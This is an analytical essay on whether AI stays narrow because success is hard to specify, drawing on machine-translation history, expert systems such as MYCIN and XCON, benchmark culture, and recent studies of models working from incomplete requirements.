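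The chain can now rent a general-purpose model that already writes decent replies, so it no longer needs a training signal. It still lacks an acceptance test, so it has the model draft each reply and a manager send it. The difficulty of specifying success used to keep the model itself narrow, and now it limits what the model is permitted to do. I think this is the strongest form of the claim for 2026, because it still holds when general models are available.

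Some evidence suggests that this kind of caution is reasonable. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, varying how clear the instructions were. Agents acted on the wrong target mostly when the instructions left the target unclear. Cues about how much damage an action could do affected the agents only weakly.

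The weak step in this argument is the assumption that builders will cut the task down. The hotel chain could instead pick a proxy for success, such as the number of guests who complain twice, and let the software do the whole job, as builders of recommendation feeds did. Predicting narrowness therefore also requires explaining why some builders settle for a proxy while others cut the task down, and much of the answer may depend on who bears the loss when the proxy is wrong.

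### Forty requirements

A small calculation shows how much a few missing requirements can matter. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any study.

Suppose a result must meet 40 requirements to count as a complete success. The client writes down 36 of them, and the system meets each of these with probability 0.995. It has to guess the other four, and guesses each correctly with probability 0.8. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of complete success is

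0.995³⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.835 × 0.410 ≈ 0.34.

If the client had written down all 40 requirements, the chance of meeting every one would be 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82. With the incomplete brief, the system still meets about 39 of the 40 on average, but about two thirds of its results fail because they miss at least one.

| Change to the example | Complete success |
|---|---|
| Client states all 40 requirements | 82% |
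| Client states 36, system guesses 4 (the original case) | 34% |
| System never fails a stated requirement | 41% |
| System guesses each unstated requirement with probability 0.95 | 68% |
| The four guesses are always all right or all wrong together | 67% |
| Three guesses are right 98% of the time and one 26% (same average) | 20% |

Guessing the unwritten requirements better helps much more than executing the written brief perfectly, which barely helps. A client who sees only the failures would have trouble telling whether the brief was incomplete or the system was unreliable, because a system that had the full brief and met each requirement 97.4% of the time would also succeed 34% of the time. Some of the failures that companies report as unreliability could therefore come from missing requirements.

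The result depends heavily on how well models guess. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Accuracy on a requirement was about 23% lower on average when the prompt left it out, a slightly bigger fall than from 0.995 to 0.8 in the example.

Results varied widely around the average. The models met 41% of unstated requirements almost perfectly (at least 98% of the time). That figure was 71% for requirements about format, but 23% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. That makes the last row of the table more realistic than the original case. Listing more requirements in the prompt could also lower performance by 19%. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and a version of Llama 3.3, all long out of date,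 so current models should be better both at meeting unstated requirements and at handling many stated ones.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running the example as an experiment. It uses 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and can question a client simulated by another model until it is ready to start. After that it gets no more help. The agent succeeds only if the finished software passes every acceptance test.

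OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the complete requirements. The figures for another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, were 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, missing information accounted for many more failures than the remaining difficulty of writing the software.

The 6% probably exaggerates the effect. The tests can run the software only in a fixed way, so an agent often has to ask the client how it will be run and what the inputs and outputs should look like. An agent that can't ask might write a good program that the tests can't run. Li and colleagues also left out design jobs that were hard to judge objectively. Their results show what happens when a definite answer exists but nobody has passed it on, which is the easiest kind of specification problem to fix, not what happens when no one has the answer.

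### People work from incomplete briefs too

An obvious objection is that none of this is specific to machines. The freelancers on Upwork also started from incomplete requests. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came out in the first quarter of the conversation between client and freelancer, and the rest later. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a long line of research in the sociology of work showing that people's work always goes beyond the task as written. Simon adds that clients expect to specify less when the architect is more distinguished. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, as Simon also mentions, but nobody restricted him to minor buildings.

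The claim therefore also has to assume that machines handle the missing part worse than people do, whether by guessing badly or by not knowing when to ask.

*SWE-Clar* can't settle that, because no people took the test under the same rules. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 67% of the tasks after asking questions. It had one advantage over a human freelancer, since the simulated client had every requirement from the start and a supervising model checked the client's replies. But it couldn't show the client a half-finished version, which was a serious handicap because clients often discover what they want when they see one.

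Even if machines are worse at this today, it is a skill they can improve. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed more of the unstated requirements than Llama did. On SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Luna by 18 percentage points when given the same incomplete briefs. On this evidence, better models should keep closing the gap described by the conditions reading, but not the one described by the objective reading.

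### What became of conversation

Lipton's own example raises a harder objection. He wrote that dialogue programs in 2016 could not match an average ten-year-old. Ten years later, conversation is AI's most widely used skill, although nobody has answered Lipton's questions and there is still no agreed formula for how kind, informative or engaging a conversation should be.

Developers avoided the questions by training models on text that people had written and on people's choices between two replies. Those choices serve as Minsky's comparator on a huge scale. The training still maximises a number, so Lipton was right that these methods need one, but he wrongly assumed that somebody must first be able to say what it should measure.

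A defender of the claim can still point out that conversation is unusually easy to test, because the person who asked reads each reply within seconds, judges it by a standard they never have to write down, and ignores it if it is bad. That would explain how chat could spread to every subject without a specification while its permissions stayed narrow.

The other two areas Lipton named fit this defence fairly well. Personal assistants that act on their own arrived only in 2026, and in medicine, experts still read the insurance-approval agent's doubtful cases. Three examples are not many, but conversation arguably has the vaguest goal of the three, and it reached the general public first. That is hard to explain if the obstacle is defining success, and much easier if it is checking the result.

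## Older explanations of stalled progress: search, common sense and hand-written knowledge

The people who watched earlier AI projects stall left detailed accounts of what went wrong, and most of them blamed something other than unspecified success. If unspecified success is what holds AI back, we would expect more of them to have complained about it.

### A toy box and a pen

In June 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about $3 million a year. These figures come from his survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, he argued that computers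 could not match human translators without human help.

In his example, a child's story, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen. Every English reader picks the playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Computers of the day lacked this knowledge. Giving the program more of the surrounding text would not have helped, because the story contains no information about size.

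When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on. People work these facts out when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

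Missing knowledge is a true rival to the claim, because success is already specified here. Everyone agrees on the right reading of the sentence, and any bilingual person can check a translation of it. Bar-Hillel even stated his standard, which was the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included. But his argument did badly as a forecast. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen", and current language models do it without difficulty. In another article, Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

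Bar-Hillel's warning about partial success has lasted better. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four. It has ruled out all but 3⁴ = 81 versions, but a fifth of the words, the hard ones, are still undecided. He used the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of a problem will take only a quarter of the effort already spent.

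Some research groups wanted to print the most likely version and accept that about 5% of it would be wrong. Bar-Hillel thought this was dangerous, because a smooth, grammatical text gives readers few clues about which parts to distrust. He preferred a rougher output that listed the alternatives and left an editor to choose. This confines the machine to a limited role, and his argument for it is close to the checking reading. Reliability also matters, since an editor would have little to do if the machine were always right. A given error rate does much more harm when readers can't see the errors, so the two explanations can both apply.

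### What the government was paying for

In *Language and Machines* (1966), the advisory committee ALPAC advised three US agencies, including the CIA, on whether to keep funding machine translation research. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. The committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human editing, and it saw no immediate prospect that one would. Hutchins (1999) notes that the committee agreed with Bar-Hillel's diagnosis and recommended machine aids for human translators.

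The machine translations quoted in the report are pretty bad. One system translated a Russian phrase about cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". In a test on physics papers, people reading unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output cut the comprehension gap to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

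Machine translation also cost more than human translation. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine output and $33 for the work of contract translators. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for human translations, which experts judged better than the Air Force's. That service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise a depressed industry with fewer than 5,000 workers.

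The committee did complain that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation", which sounds like the claim. But this was equally true of human translations, which the government went on buying. It also didn't stop the committee from seeing that machine translations were worse, because in 1966 the difference was too large to require a finer measure.

### The combinatorial explosion

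In 1972, the mathematician James Lighthill spent two months surveying AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) opens with his survey and also contains replies from researchers. Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows extremely fast with the size of the problem.

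In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining roughly 35ᵈ positions. The table is based on a computer that examines a million positions a second, which would have been very fast for 1973. It also includes figures for a program that can somehow pick out the five moves worth considering in each position.

| Moves ahead | All 35 moves: positions | Time | Best 5 moves: positions | Time |
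|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds | 625 | under 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes | 15,625 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days | 390,625 | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years | 9.8 million | 10 seconds |

A chess program that considers all 35 moves at each turn would see only about two moves further on a computer a thousand times faster. Knowing which moves to examine helps far more, and in 1973 that knowledge came from people. The best chess programs played like strong amateurs, using a scoring formula that Lighthill says their makers had built entirely from human knowledge and skill. He also found that Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, did well because its makers had studied that one problem in great detail, while general problem-solving programs always disappointed.

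The combinatorial explosion of search explains why AI stays narrow without appealing to unclear goals. A program needs knowledge to keep its search manageable, and knowledge about chess is useless in chemistry. The number of possibilities explodes even in chess, where success is perfectly defined, so this explanation rivals the claim that unspecified success keeps AI narrow. Minsky and McCarthy had already recognized that a test for success may not be enough to find a solution.

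According to Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM, AI researchers in the 1970s applied the new theory of computational complexity and found that many of their central problems were NP-complete or worse. Machines were stuck on the NP-complete ones because nobody knew a method that would always find a solution quickly, even though a proposed solution was quick to check.

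Lighthill touched on the specification claim once. Writing about programs that might one day plan for industry, he remarked that there would "always be serious difficulties" in establishing that a program's plans and decisions were acceptable. He didn't develop the thought, perhaps because no program of the time could produce a plan worth arguing about. If judging a machine's work becomes the main obstacle only once the work is good enough, the silence of most early critics is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks.

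John McCarthy disagreed with Lighthill about the main obstacle. In his reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that representing knowledge of the world in a program was the harder problem. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system built with conventional engineering. Regulators had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying it. McCarthy pointed out that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He thought AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip with potholes and perhaps some cows.

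The aim is the same on the runway and the dirt strip. A cow on the dirt strip is like the leak in McCarthy's rowboat, a reason a good plan may fail. At an airport, people have already removed the cows, so a much simpler machine will do. This control over the surroundings lets automation be both narrow and extremely reliable.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright without being able to say how. David Autor, an economist at MIT, applied this to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that computers had taken over tasks people could write down as explicit rules, but had made much less progress on tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense. He thought engineers could get around this by simplifying the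 surroundings, as they do in warehouses where robots carry shelves around a cleared floor, or by having machines infer the unspoken rules from examples.

Polanyi's paradox is mainly about the method for doing a task, though it sounds like the specification claim. Someone who can't explain how they recognise their sister can still say whether a photograph shows her. That was enough for machine learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers and doesn't require anyone to explain how they reached them. This is also the best explanation of why recognising a cat went from hopeless to routine when the definition of a cat hadn't changed.

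Sometimes, though, the standard itself is tacit, and then the paradox and the claim coincide. Mollick could not have listed in advance everything that would make a poetry course joyless, but he saw the fault in Fable's version when he looked at it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, held that everyday understanding was not a collection of facts and rules that a programmer could write down. He also warned against the "first-step fallacy", Bar-Hillel's term for treating any improvement in a program, however trivial, as progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

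A public demonstration of machine translation in 1954 produced neat sentences such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." ALPAC printed them next to the output of four systems from a decade later, which was much harder to read. The 1954 system had worked on simple or specially selected text, while the later ones had to translate a real article on space biology.

The warning is less useful for deciding which first steps will lead to further progress. Elaine Rich's leading 1983 AI textbook spent two sentences dismissing learning programs that start from a random network, because none had met "with any degree of success". Haigh quotes the passage in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of his columns. Deep learning grew out of that line of work. Anyone applying the warning about the first-step fallacy in 1983 could reasonably have made the same mistake.

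### The one-year-old

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests like an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that evolution has had about a billion years to refine seeing and moving, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People therefore misjudge what is difficult. Marvin Minsky, whom Mitchell also quotes, wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

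Of the older accounts, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the specification claim. Crossing a crowded pavement without bumping into anybody is a clear goal that a child can state and anyone watching can check. Yet robots were terrible at such tasks for decades, and Lighthill reported that even the eye-hand coordination an octopus can learn had needed formidable engineering. If unclear success were the main obstacle, walking and grasping should have been among the first skills machines mastered.

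Moravec's paradox has its own weakness as an explanation, because tasks seem to move from hard to easy. In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages as relatively easy for machines, although Bar-Hillel had earlier offered a proof that it was impossible. Mitchell listed conversation as hard, but it no longer belongs in that group. If people adjust a rule after each success, it describes the past better than it predicts the future, and the claim about specification risks the same fault.

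### XCON and MYCIN

After general methods proved disappointing, many researchers turned to *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had caused it and went back to the expert. The slowness of this work became known as the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*.

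The reasoning part of such a program was fairly general. Researchers at Stanford removed the medical rules from a program called MYCIN and kept the rest as Emycin, a shell that could take rules from other fields. Each new field still needed its own interviews, so each finished product was narrow. However, the method required only an expert who could recognise a wrong answer, not a definition of success.

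The most publicised expert system was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into configurations the factory could build. According to Haigh, the first release had 480 rules. Textbooks and magazines reported that it removed a long process of review and testing, which cut delivery times by months. DEC estimated that XCON and one related system saved it over $40 million a year. Success was easy to check because a computer missing a necessary cable does not work.

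MYCIN advised doctors on infections, and its makers tested it unusually well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult cases of meningitis in which doctors had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the microbe. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. They didn't know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a program.

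| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases a majority found acceptable (of 10) | Cases that left a treatable microbe uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

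The best of the five faculty specialists scored 62.5%, only two ratings behind MYCIN, so it is fairer to say the program matched the specialists than beat them. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, but few AI systems of the period had evidence this good.

MYCIN never went into routine use in clinics. Unspecified success could explain this, because the specialists who judged its prescriptions could not agree on what a good one was. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin. Four of the eight specialists had made the same choice, but the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable. Yu and colleagues write that it may be difficult in clinical medicine "to define precisely what constitutes appropriate therapy".

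Judging the advice was also hard. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, describes two earlier studies in which experts approved of about 75% of the program's advice. The team could not tell whether that was good, because nobody knew how much approval a human expert's advice would get. In the second study, some specialists took more than a year to return their forms, despite a small payment.

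But the same judges gave the five specialists an average of only 55.5%, and the specialists were still allowed to treat patients. Disagreement about the right answer therefore can't by itself explain why hospitals employed the doctors but didn't use MYCIN. The program also went unused even though it was only meant to give advice and a doctor would make the final decision. According to the argument about confined roles, that arrangement should have made up for the lack of an agreed standard.

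The reasons recorded at the time were mostly practical. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. *The Problem of Evaluation* adds that a system which takes too much of its users' time may fail even if it excels at everything else. Essentially no expert system had then been formally tested for acceptance by its intended users. These questions suggest that cost, liability and organisation were obstacles, but they are not findings about why MYCIN failed.

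MYCIN provides some support for the checking explanation. Its makers thought it would be most valuable to doctors with limited experience of a particular infection, but those doctors were also the least able to tell when its advice was wrong.

XCON went into use and MYCIN did not, but the comparison can't show which of checkability, ownership and the seriousness of an error mattered, because the systems differed in all three. Only XCON had checkable results. DEC also used it on its own orders, kept the savings and could send a missing cable later. A hospital using MYCIN would have depended on somebody else's program in cases where a mistake could kill a patient.

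XCON's later history also shows that a system can be hard to maintain even when its task is checkable. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost the company $150,000 a year, an invented but fairly generous figure, the total would have been about $9 million, well below the savings DEC reported. Smaller companies had no such savings to offset the cost. Haigh writes that most struggled to build the skills they needed, and that businesses that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. Mitchell attributes the disappointment to the systems' brittleness, because the specialists had relied on common sense that was never written into the rules.

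The Cyc project also tried to write down common sense. Its founder, Doug Lenat, estimated in the 1980s that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that it did not achieve its grand vision, perhaps partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. Bar-Hillel's doubts about a universal encyclopedia were justified as long as people had to write it by hand.

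### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that funding and interest did not collapse for AI as a whole between 1974 and 1980. Popular histories often call this period the first "AI winter" and attribute it to Lighthill's report and other criticism. SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the decade.

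Some elite laboratories probably did suffer, partly for political reasons. Haigh says the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh. The US Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the main defence research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Haigh places the real AI winter in the late 1980s, after the expert-system boom.

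Membership figures measure interest, and a field can grow quickly while its central problems stay unsolved, so Haigh's evidence doesn't refute Lighthill on the technical difficulties. But it means that a fall in funding is poor evidence of what machines could or couldn't do, and it is a reason to doubt any theory that explains the "first winter" too neatly.

Mitchell explains the cycle of boom and disappointment by four mistakes in how people think about intelligence:

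- They treat success at a narrow task as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence, which is Dreyfus's point.
- They assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, which is Moravec's.
- They use "wishful mnemonics", a phrase from the computer scientist Drew McDermott for names that assume what they ought to prove, such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and owes nothing to the body or emotions.

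These mostly explain why people expected too much, not why the systems fell short. The wishful mnemonics come closest to the specification claim. If researchers name a test "reading comprehension", a high score looks like comprehension, even when the system has found a shortcut in the questions. The name makes it easy to miss the gap between a proxy and what people wanted it to measure.

Mitchell's last point has held up worst. She doubted that anyone could separate general intelligence from emotions, a body and a sense of self, but language models have since learned to do most intellectual work on a computer well, largely from text. Her argument may still hold for physical work.

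### What learning from data changed

Learning from data removed the obstacle that Bar-Hillel, the knowledge engineers and Lenat ran into. Models picked up facts such as the sizes of toy boxes and pens from enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing rules for them, along with much of the common sense that experts had never thought to mention. Recognising handwriting, which Lighthill thought "completely out of reach", became routine once people could supply enough labelled examples for models to learn from.

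Some hand-written knowledge has come back on a smaller scale. The long prompts that Pan and colleagues found, full of policies and exceptions, do for one company what a knowledge engineer's rules once did. They supply details that a model can't learn from public text, such as the order in which a particular insurer wants its forms.

The combinatorial explosion remains, since it is a matter of arithmetic, but programs can now learn the knowledge that limits the search. AlphaGo learned from games which moves were worth considering, so people no longer had to write that knowledge by hand. Machines have only partly matched Moravec's one-year-old. They learned to see well enough for Waymo's cars to drive in cities, but progress in handling everyday objects has been slower, plausibly because the web has far more writing than records of what hands feel and do.

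Bar-Hillel's other worry has become more serious. The translations ALPAC looked at were so clumsy that readers knew to be careful, but a modern model's mistakes are usually as fluent as the rest of its writing. Training on more text improves the average answer but doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones.

More data would not have settled the penicillin case either. A model trained on the eight specialists' prescriptions would have learned that half the specialists added a second drug, but it could not have learned from those prescriptions which half was right.

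## How tasks with clear scores came to steer AI research

Speech recognition is easy to score because two typists who listen to the same recording will write down nearly the same words, whereas MYCIN's judges could not agree on the right drugs. In the 1980s, this gave AI researchers a new way to compare their work. A sociological version of the specification claim starts from this change and holds that AI became good at narrow tasks because researchers, funders and companies chose tasks they could score. This could be true even if success in other tasks can be defined, as long as scored work attracts the money and the people.

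In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet writes that if AI has succeeded only at narrow tasks, this may be because people could define their goal precisely and measure progress towards it only on those tasks.

### Speech recognition and the shared task

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the history through archives, publication counts and 45 interviews. From the 1960s, the US defence research agency DARPA gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. The laboratories disagreed about what intelligence was, with McCarthy favouring logic and Minsky many small interacting modules, and they had no common way to compare their progress. In the 1980s, some of DARPA's programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded. According to one account, they relied on the "atmosphere, body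 language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers gave talks.

This supports the specification claim better than most of what the early critics wrote, because here a whole field lacked an agreed test of success.

Speech recognition was in a worse position than most of AI. In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive behind the ALPAC report, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol, and most funding for the field had ended. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team would build a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would test the programs on recordings the teams had never heard. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods.

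DARPA named this the Common Task Framework. Researchers now call such a test a *benchmark*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its parts as a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and testing portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

In the first contest, in 1987, a team from Carnegie Mellon University that used hand-written rules competed against the company BBN. BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow which. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rules easily.

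The researchers knew that counting correct words was crude, since missing "not" lowers the score as much as missing "the". It still worked, because a contest can use a proxy measure as long as the competitors accept it. DARPA therefore never had to define complete success in understanding speech.

Once DARPA had a score, a manager who knew nothing about phonetics could see which team was ahead and fund it. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could test an idea every hour. Newcomers could enter the field without joining McCarthy's camp or Minsky's, and could start from the last winner's published method. Other branches of AI copied the arrangement, and eventually a record score was nearly required to publish at the main conferences.

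By then, working on anything the score didn't measure was bad for a researcher's career. Koch and Peterson give the example of the learning curve, a graph showing how a program's accuracy rises as it sees more training examples. These graphs were popular in early machine-learning papers and made programs that learned from little data look good. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced them, so a program that needed a thousand times more examples no longer looked worse.

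### Chess

Researchers already had a clear score in chess decades earlier, without DARPA's involvement. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon recommended chess as a problem for computers because its moves and goal were clearly defined, and because it was neither trivial nor too difficult. Researchers later called chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to keep in a laboratory.

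Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that Go, draughts and Nim have rules as definite as those of chess. Clear rules made chess a candidate for AI research, but they can't explain why researchers chose it over the other games. Chess also had prestige, and many programmers already played it. It had a written notation that turned old games into data, numerical ratings for players, and tournaments that computers could enter.

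Shannon described two kinds of chess program. Type A examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while Type B examines only promising moves, as good human players do. Shannon preferred Type B, but Type A was easier to program and improved with faster computers. After a Type A program won the Association for Computing Machinery's computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had wanted a program that found good moves for the right reasons, but tournament scores depended only on the results of games.

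In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. They would have ended up with "very fast fruit flies" but learned only a little science.

Ensmenger agrees that computer chess produced little theory, but blames the dominance of Type A search more than the game itself. At the time, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, and some researchers hoped that Go, which has far too many positions for Type A search, would lead them to more general methods. It did, and a successor to AlphaGo used a single method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Go has as exact a goal as chess, so an exact goal doesn't necessarily produce a narrow method, though it does when a narrow method is enough to win.

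### ImageNet and the narrowing of methods

In the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs had to name the objects in photographs. The contest gave researchers about 1.3 million labelled pictures, far more than earlier datasets had. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design was nearly identical to a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips designed for video games.

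Neural networks were unfashionable at the time. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept them, if it ever did. Nobody can test that guess, but in the speech contests, too, researchers adopted a method that many of them had dismissed, because its scores were hard to dispute.

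The same pressure to set records later discouraged researchers from trying other methods. Most made slight improvements to the current record-holder, because that was the safest way to set a new record. Koch and Peterson analysed about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 in 14 leading AI venues. Work on deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers, took off in 2013. Work on the other main families of methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture".

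*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should reward ideas over leaderboard gains, adds that many of these improvements are fragile. A different test set or random starting point can reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores, though AlexNet's lead was too large for that to matter.

It is hard to say how much of the narrowing came from benchmarks. Koch and Peterson also attribute it to graphics chips and to the data and money of companies such as Google and Facebook. Other methods could not benefit as much from extra chips and data, so researchers might have converged on deep learning under any system that rewarded accuracy.

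As the field settled on one approach, its products became more general. In 2013, researchers at Google showed that a network could learn useful relationships from the simple task of predicting words in ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Language models grew out of that idea. Koch and Peterson suggest that the best argument for the monoculture may be that it brought AI closer to its founders' dream of a general machine than the earlier years of free exploration had.

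### Scores for general ability

As scores became more important, researchers also built benchmarks for abilities much broader than transcription. The leader of the ImageNet project later described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". GLUE, a set of English tests from 2018, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can measure generality of this kind. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

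Their main objection concerns *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what people think it measures. A real test of language understanding would start from a theory of what understanding involves. GLUE's makers instead asked colleagues for suggestions and received about 30. They discarded some because of licensing problems or awkward formats, and others because existing programs did too well on them. In all the remaining tests, a program had to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences.

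In 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE benchmark, and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". DeBERTa was good at choosing among given answers but could not hold a conversation.

Averaging scores across tasks causes another problem, because different tasks can need different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises but not somebody deciding which mushrooms to eat. A company can't learn from a leaderboard whether a model is good enough for its own work. Even if the agent had scored very high on a general benchmark, the insurance-approval team would still have had to build its own test set to find out how often it misjudged a treatment.

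Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or writing tests for a particular weakness.

Chollet's more basic objection is that skill at a task differs from the ability to acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. But Chollet says a program's makers can give it skill by writing in the knowledge or by having it study millions of games. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

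Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't solve this, because developers still know the tasks in advance and can train for them. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of small visual puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, and developers don't see the final test puzzles.

### What the leading laboratories test

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, apply the sociological account to current models. They argue that AI advances where training data and metrics are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. To see what the laboratories measure, they collected all 37 benchmarks in the late-2025 launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and sorted them into three tiers by the most advanced mental function each tests.

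| Tier | Examples of functions | Benchmarks, of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI already does well | Seeing, understanding language, recognising faces | Almost none test these alone |
| 2: partial progress | Planning, logical reasoning, working memory | Nearly all |
| 3: rarely explored | Changing strategy, reading other people's intentions, lifelong learning | Two clear cases |

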